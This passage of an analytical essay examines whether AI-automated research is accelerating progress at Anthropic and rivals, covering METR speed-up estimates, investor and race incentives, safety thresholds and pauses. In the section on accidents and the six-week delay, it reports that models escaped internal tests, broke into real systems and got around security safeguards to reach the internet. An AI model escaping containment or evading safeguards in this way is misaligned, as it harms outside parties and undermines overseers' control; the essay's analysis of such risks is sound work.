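| Anthropic's research staff, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
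| Anthropic's staff, informally, by November 2026 | about 12 | 3.9 |

Every row shows a speed-up, but the estimates differ on whether AI has made software progress 1.5 times as fast or nearly four times as fast.

### What a doubled pace implies about the researchers

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writes that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have had the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. Cotra uses the same idea to work backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

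A model's capability depends on its training compute and its algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra assumes a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress. If labour and experiments are about equally important in finding better algorithms, and only labour has sped up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that AI may now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and observes that this fits the researchers' own reports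 of twelvefold surprisingly well.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the tenfold figure depends heavily on the starting estimate. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, and 80% of the acceleration due to AI, algorithms need to improve only about 1.6 times as fast, and squaring that gives less than three. Squaring also assumes that research compute grew no faster than usual. If Anthropic expanded it in step with its researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli thinks it would, a two- to threefold speed-up of researchers would be enough for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. That is close to Kwa's estimate from the code. Harder ideas would raise both results somewhat, but a doubled pace alone does not show that researchers are working ten times as fast.

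### Superintelligence within a year, or a loop that fades

Cotra claims that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It would compound if better models sped up researchers more, and those researchers then produced still better models sooner.

A simple series shows how this can produce a period as short as a year. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles every time it makes that much progress, the next two years' worth would take six months, the next three months, and so on. All the steps after October 2026 would take one year in total. The later steps become impossible once models cannot be designed and trained any faster, but a great deal could happen before then.

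Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed their forecasts within days of METR's publication. Even the most aggressive version of the model they had been using gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. All of them now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their simpler methods assumes no further acceleration and still reaches that point by the end of 2027, so progress could be very fast even without compounding.

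Others who take METR's findings seriously are less confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%, and warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates dramatically change the date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%.

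Even if METR is right, progress may not be compounding. While a company keeps adding people and chips, a loop with a strength of 0.5 doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, and one with a strength of 0.67 triples it. These strengths span Cotra's two- to threefold range, and both are well below the threshold of 1. If AI was already helping substantially before October 2025, the strength would have to be higher, but it could still be below 1. On this view, Anthropic has moved from one steady pace to a faster one. The next two years' worth of progress will again take one year, and progress would slow if the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

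Cotra's point that ideas get harder to find leads to a similar conclusion. If AI sped up researchers tenfold and then stopped getting better at helping them, researchers would run out of easy ideas and progress would gradually slow towards its old pace.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which favours compounding. But Anthropic redacted the details, and Tadepalli suggests that compute for experiments may not look like a bottleneck because Anthropic can assign more of it to research. A growing speed-up isn't enough to show compounding either. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November. A fading feedback loop could produce the same rise before progress settles at a new steady pace.

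The two accounts imply different amounts of progress by April 2027. If the acceleration compounds as in the series above, Anthropic should by then have made about two more years of progress, measured at the old pace, compared with about one if the acceleration has levelled off. The index may not show the difference clearly, because a full year of data left METR with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Half a year of data would give a wider interval, and the benchmarks would be closer to saturation.

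A more informative test would compare how much each new model adds to research effort with its gain on the index. On the rough calibration described earlier, the loop sustains itself only if each point on the index adds more than about 15% to research effort. Anthropic could estimate this by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same compute for experiments, and comparing the value of what they discover. Such a trial would avoid the problem that ended METR's, since nobody would have to work without AI. The company would need to repeat it over several generations of models and publish how much its research compute had grown over that time. If the contribution per point kept rising past the threshold with research compute held fixed, that would support Cotra's extrapolation. If it levelled off below the threshold, the doubled pace would be ordinary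 progress happening faster, and would depend on a growing supply of people and chips.

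## Why would a private company try to build the loop?

A company can start building the loop without knowing whether it will sustain itself. Even a loop that fades can double the pace of progress, and some investors will pay for a small chance of a much larger speedup, perhaps even if the project could end in disaster.

### Riches, failure or the end of money

In the 2012 book chapter *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, the economist James D. Miller describes three ways a company's attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, can end. The company may fail and lose its investors' money, or succeed and make them enormously rich. It may also set off an intelligence explosion that makes money worthless by ending scarcity, creating a strange world without money or killing everyone.

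Miller argued that investors can ignore the third outcome when they choose where to put their money. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, he compared that outcome to an asteroid that may hit the earth. In his view, anyone should be willing to bet everything they own that it will miss, since nobody will be around to collect if it hits.

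Suppose a company has a 5% chance of returning 30 times the stake and otherwise loses it all. The expected return is 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 times the stake. The company then switches to a reckless plan with the same 5% chance of success, but a 75% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of ordinary failure.

| | Safer plan | Reckless plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of riches | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of ordinary failure | 95% | 20% |
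| Chance of catastrophe | 0% | 75% |
| Expected return, counting every outcome | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Expected return, counting only worlds where money still matters | 1.5 times | 6 times |

Under the reckless plan, money still matters in only 25% of cases, and the company makes its investors rich in 20% of those. An investor who wants an expected return of at least three times the stake would fund the reckless plan but not the safer one.

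But the reckless plan makes other investments less likely to pay without improving the company's own chances. Suppose a share fund returns 1.1 times the stake whenever money has value. If the reckless plan goes ahead, the fund pays out in only a quarter of cases, so its expected return falls to about 0.28 times the stake. The company's expected return is 1.5 times the stake under either plan, which is what matters to somebody deciding whether to invest the money or spend it this year. Miller's argument therefore explains why investors might prefer a dangerous company to a safe one, but not why they would save more to fund it.

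Miller argues that a self-interested investor has little reason to refuse to fund a dangerous project, because one investor's refusal usually does almost nothing to reduce the risk. Miller's example is a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps also a monster that would destroy civilisation. If one investor refuses, another will probably step in, and the company may not need any one person's money. Even if this company never opens the mine, somebody will eventually dig there, if only because the metal has military uses. If refusing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 74.9999%, an investor who stays out bears the same danger as everyone else and gives up the profit. The investors could stop the project if they all refused, but each can decide only for themselves.

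In a comment printed with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that share prices reflect what a company will earn if money keeps its value, whereas people care about what happens overall. But he found Miller's assumptions extreme. Miller had imagined one public company developing the whole system at once and succeeding before anyone could react. Hanson expected a whole industry, in which firms each make a small part of the product, compete with others making the same part, and improve it gradually. Miller replied that his analysis is worthless to anyone who considers a sudden explosion unlikely enough. He saw a significant chance that AI would go from human level to something vastly smarter within days, though he conceded that the history of technology supports Hanson's view.

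The industry of 2026 looks more like Hanson's scenario. Several developers compete, they improve their models in steps, and rivals have time to respond. Even the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic is far too slow to transform the world overnight. This weakens Miller's argument, because money would keep its value through most of what can go wrong on a gradual path. If a model breaks into other companies' systems, the developer may face lawsuits, lose customers and attract regulation, all at its shareholders' expense.

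Anthropic has told investors about both kinds of loss. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages are about risks. One is that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, which could harm its reputation and business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is Miller's third outcome. The law requires companies to disclose risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the outcome is. But it does show that investors can know about the danger when they buy the shares.

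Hanson also thought private firms might handle such a project better than public ones. A controlling shareholder manages most private firms, and he expected such firms to take account of worlds in which money loses its value. Anthropic combines features of private and public firms. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, through a single share with no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. The people in control can therefore take the risk of catastrophe into account even if investors who buy the shares do not.

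Private developers are pursuing the loop anyway. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement its core business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. So competition may matter more than the investors Miller discusses.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

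A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The price is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its own safety level, the benefit equals the price:

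s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so it has less to lose from being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

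| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams always increases the danger. Adding teams nearly always does too, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. More surprisingly, once the leading team can see a rival close behind, it takes only as much care as its lead allows. With e at 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2.

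I would not conclude from this that secrecy makes AI safer.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, and reaches the opposite conclusion. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The second model is probably the better guide, because developers have been reacting to each other for years.

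The right value of e depends on whose interests a company serves. Its employees would presumably much rather see a rival succeed than die in a disaster, so for them e should be low. For its shareholders, losing a winner-take-all race could be nearly as bad as a disaster, since their shares would be worth little either way, and this pushes e towards 1. If several developers can profit, e is lower for shareholders too.

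*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests the pressure on real people in a game. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. In the model with public information, the leader decides how much risk to run, whereas the experiment suggests watching the developers who are losing ground. But players in a game have much less to gain or lose than a company does.

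*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly racing companies would move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies take 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. As in the older model, each company races harder when there are more competitors.

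Gan attributes the hurry mostly to the desire to win. At the racing speed, slowing down enough to add a month would cut the cumulative hazard (the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by 0.083. A company that was merely impatient, and ignored the harm to its rivals, would accept the extra month for a cut of just 0.0075, so impatience alone doesn't explain the racing. However, Gan chose the strength of the desire to win so that the companies would race at this speed, and took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The calculation therefore shows how much companies would have to care about winning to behave this way, but it isn't evidence that they care that much.

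### Does a small lead grow?

Automated research could make it more valuable to lead in AI. If a developer's models do its research, the developer with the best models improves fastest, and a small lead may become a large one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that this could severely erode the checks on power between companies and between states, so the leader might gain power as well as money. Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* that Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, already credits recursive self-improvement for much of the laboratory's stronger competitive position.

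A leading developer's advantage in capability grows if progress accelerates. If two developers follow the same path three months apart and capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always 19% ahead. But if each doubling takes half as long as the last (12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on), the leader is 19% ahead after 12 months, twice as capable as its rival after 21 months, and almost five times as capable about ten weeks later. The rival is still three months behind throughout. If each doubling took longer than the last, the leader's advantage would shrink.

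A software lead therefore compounds only if the loop is above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and the loop fell below that threshold in the rough calibration described earlier. Revenue could also widen a lead, though more slowly, if the better model brings in more money and the company uses it to buy more chips.

The economist Parker Whitfill doubts that even a strong loop would protect a company's lead. Suppose a company uses one model to build a second and the second to build a third, then sells access to the third. A rival can buy that access and use the model to build a fourth, catching up without paying to develop the first three. Whitfill does not extend this doubt to the speed-up itself, and in a note that METR (2026) published, he and Tom Cunningham write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

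Besides keeping its best model for internal use, the leader can sell only products that the model makes, or forbid customers to use it to build competitors. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that the big developers' terms of service already stop outsiders from running the same loop. But terms of service are hard to enforce. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, and a rival that steals a model does not need to buy access.

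Keeping the best model private is safer, but the developer loses revenue and may put off investors. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, from 2025, reported that developers could not hide their best work without risking their valuations, which depended on investors believing they had a technical edge. Tom Davidson of Forethought told the magazine that this might change once internal AI systems did most of the research. A company with plenty of income from other businesses, such as Google, could presumably keep its best model private for longer than a startup could.

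*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes two measures of a lead that people often confuse: how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead. If ideas and models spread quickly, a company can be a year ahead by the first measure and only a few months ahead by the second. That gives the company a reason to keep moving fast, but it also makes the lead worth less than the compounding argument suggests.

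### Cheaper researchers

A company may want cheaper research whether or not it believes it is in a race. Transformer reported that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure researchers from rivals. Davidson guessed that at most a few dozen people drove the biggest innovations in AI. Unlike those people, a model can be copied, and a company can run as many copies as its chips allow.

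In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American developer would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. OpenAI's agents did not work enough hours in August to reach that scale. Even if each hour were worth an hour of a researcher's time, they would have made the effective workforce only about four times as large. But OpenAI's use of agents was growing so quickly that the prediction may still come true.

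The savings are likely to be smaller than the head count suggests, for two reasons. First, the highest-paid researchers are presumably paid for their judgement, where AI is weakest, so a company may automate most of its research and still have to bid for the same few people. Second, if every developer has abundant AI researchers, they will all want more chips for experiments. If the supply of chips cannot keep up, prices will rise and part of the saving will go to the companies that make and rent out chips, which have their own reasons to encourage the loop.

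### What investors are paying for

Several startups exist mainly to build some version of the loop, and investors have funded them generously. GV, a lead investor in Recursive, argues in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the loop can close because AI is code and AI can now write code. Recursive's first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI research before other sciences. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) covered the company's launch. Discovery Loop, which the former Google researcher Jeff Dean started with three colleagues in August 2026, aims to automate work in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean (2026) announced its funding in December in *Our Seed Round*. Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, plans to sell automated AI research to organisations that have no machine-learning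 team. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026) describes the work of Ricursive, a different company from Recursive, on AI chip design.

| Company | Raised | Valuation | Staff when reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | $650 million | $4.65 billion | fewer than 30 | GV, Tech.eu |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | not given | 43 | Dean |
| Mirendil | $200 million | $1 billion | not given | Dina |
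| Ricursive | $335 million | $4 billion | fewer than 10 | The Star |

Together they raised about $2.4 billion. This is a lot for companies with so few staff, but less than Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic alone spent on research compute in 2025. A venture fund can lose money on most of its companies and still do well from one, so the valuations do not mean that investors expect the loop to work. Miller's example, with a 5% chance of a thirtyfold return, is a bet of this kind. For Recursive, a thirtyfold return would mean a valuation of about $140 billion.

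The startups' results so far are modest evidence. Amazon (2026) announced in July that Recursive's system had set records on three benchmarks, including one where the human record had withstood two years of competition. The benchmarks are scored tasks on which AI agents already did well. Dean reports that Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, a figure that counts attempts whether or not they succeeded. Dean also reports that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but doesn't specify the metrics.

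Companies that sell chips and cloud computing profit from the attempt whether or not it succeeds, and some of them have invested in it. The chipmaker Nvidia has put money into Recursive and Mirendil, and the investment arm of its competitor AMD has backed Recursive. Recursive agreed to spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud services, and the Amazon executive Jason Bennett described self-improving AI as creating "a compounding demand for compute".

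Discovery Loop's backers also include Geoffrey Hinton. According to Transformer, he is one of the researchers who have warned that self-improving AI could threaten humanity's existence. Hinton may like the company's aim of speeding up science, or trust its founders. But as Miller predicted, someone who feared the loop could make the same investment if they thought refusing would change nothing.

### "Somebody else will do it"

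Developers make the same argument about themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Richard Socher, who runs Recursive, rejects even a pause that everyone joins. Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him as saying that such a pause would help those at the top of the race, since slowing everyone equally keeps the leader ahead. Socher also thinks other countries will not slow down until they lead.

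Each company's position suits its own interests, since a leader loses most by stopping alone and a startup loses most if everyone stops. Either could still be right, but their interests are a reason to check the argument. It is weaker for a leading developer than for Miller's investor. A small investor's refusal changes almost nothing, but if a leading developer stopped, the next one might need months to reach the same point, and it would no longer have the leader's models to learn from. In Gan's model, when one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals also slow down part of the way, though the effect is much smaller than that of a rule for everyone.

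Fudenberg and Koh show that the belief can also be self-fulfilling. In their model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and each firm is large enough to affect the risk. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would rather protect its future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so each firm does best to match what it expects its rival to do, even though the technology and the danger are the same either way.

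Companies that believe a rival will build the loop anyway may therefore be right only because their rivals believe it too. This belief is hardest to dispel when companies can't see what the others are doing. A developer that learns of a rival's progress only when a product comes out has to guess how far ahead the rival's internal models are, and it could lose the race if it guesses too low.

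## What could make a company hold back?

A company that ignored its rivals and cared only about profit would still limit its spending on automated research, because the returns, unlike the costs, are uncertain. Several ordinary features of the business also reduce those returns.

### Chips that could be earning money

A chip that runs an experiment or a research agent cannot serve a customer at the same time. Fortune's account of a filing that Anthropic made on 2 November 2026 gives a sense of how much this matters. In the third quarter of the year, the company took in $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

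The operating loss was only about 3% of revenue. Anthropic could probably have avoided it by renting somewhat less computing power for research, so the cost did not stop a company with patient investors. It may matter more in future. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth fell to about 47%, from about 144% the quarter before, and the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic will owe the money whether it uses its chips for research or to serve customers, but only serving customers brings in revenue straight away. If growth keeps slowing, investors may want more of the chips used for customers.

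A company with enough chips for its busiest hours has some sitting idle at night, and using them for research costs little more than the electricity. Better agents also make research a better use of chips, because each hour of chip time then produces more progress.

For now, spending on agents can stop paying off quite soon. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test that METR published in July 2026, based on the public contest to reach GPT-2's level as fast as possible. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each 1% speed-up had cost about $2,500 of their labour. An agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. A company watching its budget would stop the agent there and pay a person instead. The agent's result comes from a single run, though, and a better model would probably get further before levelling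 off.

New chips also need data centres to house them. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If this continues, companies will have fewer chips to divide between research and customers.

### Discoveries that leak

A company also weighs only the part of a discovery's value that it can keep. Suppose a new training method saves a developer $100 million a month and will be useful for two years. If rivals work it out after six months, the developer will probably have to pass most of the later savings on to customers by lowering its prices to compete. It then keeps about $600 million of a $2.4 billion gain, and would lose money if it spent more than that on the search.

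Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that developers take the danger of leaks seriously. Customers also keep much of the value even when nothing leaks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that asked people how much money they would want for giving up AI chatbots. The estimated benefit to users was substantially larger than the companies' revenue.

Copying by rivals would discourage investment less if the loop were fast. If a company replaces each method after three months and rivals need six months to copy it, they learn only methods the company has already abandoned. Automated research may also leak less, because fewer employees would know each idea and be able to take it to another employer.

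### Research that customers do not need

Better algorithms are worth money only if they lead to something customers want. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. If they are right, a company might earn more by training its models to handle invoices or insurance claims than by automating its own research. The narrow acceleration described earlier, in which models get much better at finding algorithms but little better at anything else, would earn the company less than it hoped.

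A survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, gives some support to this view. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. But Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so customers are clearly buying AI. This is partly because the narrow skills overlap with the commercial ones. A model that programs well can help develop the next model and can also be sold to any company that employs programmers.

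Some algorithms would be useful only to a company with many more chips than it has. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 20, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. A company has no reason to look for an algorithm that is better than its compute can make use of, and it could not test one if it found it.

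This would slow a loop that had to run on a fixed number of chips, but perhaps only at first. Cunningham and colleagues point out that past research may have favoured large training runs because companies kept buying chips. Companies that expected a long chip shortage might look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

### Accidents and reputations

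Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal tests in the summer of 2026, and that some of them broke into real systems. Anyone harmed by such an accident may sue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he also wants regulation because he thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that the incentives are misaligned.

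Liability doesn't fully deter companies, partly because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident does $10 trillion of damage and the company is worth $1 trillion, shareholders bear at most a tenth of the cost. Liability also discourages releases more than research. A model that helps to build its successor inside a secure laboratory harms nobody outside until something goes badly wrong, so fear of lawsuits could even encourage a company to keep its best models to itself. Doing so would delay the company's revenue but wouldn't necessarily slow the feedback loop.

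Amodei puts more faith in reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

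Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that a company can lead this other race only by racing towards superintelligence, which encourages everyone else to do the same. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Recruits would have less influence if AI took over most of the research, because companies would need fewer people and have less reason to worry about what they think.

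### Thresholds the companies set for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written policies that require extra precautions once a model is good enough at AI research. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model rates "High" for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It rates "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

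A High rating requires tighter security to prevent theft of the model. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has now rated a model High for self-improvement for the first time. This is consistent with its announcement of an automated research intern, which does much of a research engineer's work. OpenAI has not reached the Critical level, so it does not have to stop development.

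Anthropic's threshold is AI that could produce two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. The company has written that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning version of it. Under the policy that applied in 2025, Anthropic would then have needed stronger security and a written explanation of how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. If it couldn't meet the required standard, it had to pause training. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It now relies more on publishing risk assessments, including the August assessment of automated research that METR reviewed.

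These thresholds are better than nothing, but a company that wants to continue could easily decide that it has not crossed one. METR's estimates of the recent speed-up were above or below twofold depending on the method, so an honest analyst could reach either conclusion. The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with that of 2024 and 2025, while the policy uses an average that goes back to 2018.

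OpenAI's fivefold test has a different weakness in that it takes months to apply. In the earlier series, where the pace doubles each time a company has made another two years' worth of progress at the old pace, it would rise from four times the old pace to eight times in April 2027. If OpenAI then watched for three months to be sure, it would make another two years' worth of progress in that time. The other test for a Critical rating, whether a model is a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but somebody would have to judge whether a model met it.

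### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the initial training on text) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance frontier capabilities to projects such as alignment. According to Johnson, the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and for a time it limited its own staff's use of one model. Of these measures, only the limit on staff use directly restricts the loop.

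OpenAI had already slowed down, though less willingly. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates, using its model, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and agents will keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January can include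 whatever they find.

Both could be right, because they measure different things. If the next model goes on sale six weeks late, Anthropic loses six weeks of revenue from it and perhaps part of its lead. The delay postpones dangerous AI by only a few days, so most of the benefit has to come from Anthropic's security and alignment work during those six weeks.

Outsiders can't easily tell even how much the company gave up by delaying. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that moving researchers to safety work is a real sacrifice, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. These replies give reasons to doubt that the pause was fake, but it could still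 have come at a convenient time for Anthropic.

Amodei also announced an experiment that could matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland gives these estimates of what such waits would do if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress:

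| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

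A wait can achieve more than a single delay because it recurs with every generation. It also sets a lower limit on what Ord calls the generation time. If a generation takes six months, an extra 14 days makes it 8% longer. If a generation takes two weeks, the same wait doubles it. The wait therefore delays a company little while progress is slow and slows the loop most when it is running fastest. With a 90-day wait, a company could use at most about four successive generations in a year. But the wait covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company could keep using older models for research, or describe a significant improvement as minor.

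### Two games with nearly the same payoffs

Anthropic could take these steps partly because they were small. Before holding back for longer, a company would want to know what its rivals would do. In the race model described earlier, companies chose how careful to be. A simpler game, in which each of two companies either holds back or races, is enough to show what an agreement has to achieve.

In the first version, the payoffs to one company are:

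| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The company does better by racing in either case, and so does its rival. They both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both holding back. An agreement to hold back does not help, because each would do better by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

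The second version changes only the payoff from racing alone:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 2 | 1 |

A company that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to do the same, so an agreement can last without outside enforcement. But it is also stable for both to race, because neither wants to be the only one to hold back. This game is called a stag hunt. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is above one half. For an agreement to work, each company therefore has to believe that its rival will probably keep to it.

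Restraint is harder to sustain with more companies. Suppose one racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone else, and each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others. With five rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 59%, which is just enough to make holding back the better choice. With seven it is 48%, and racing becomes the better choice, even though every company would prefer that all of them held back.

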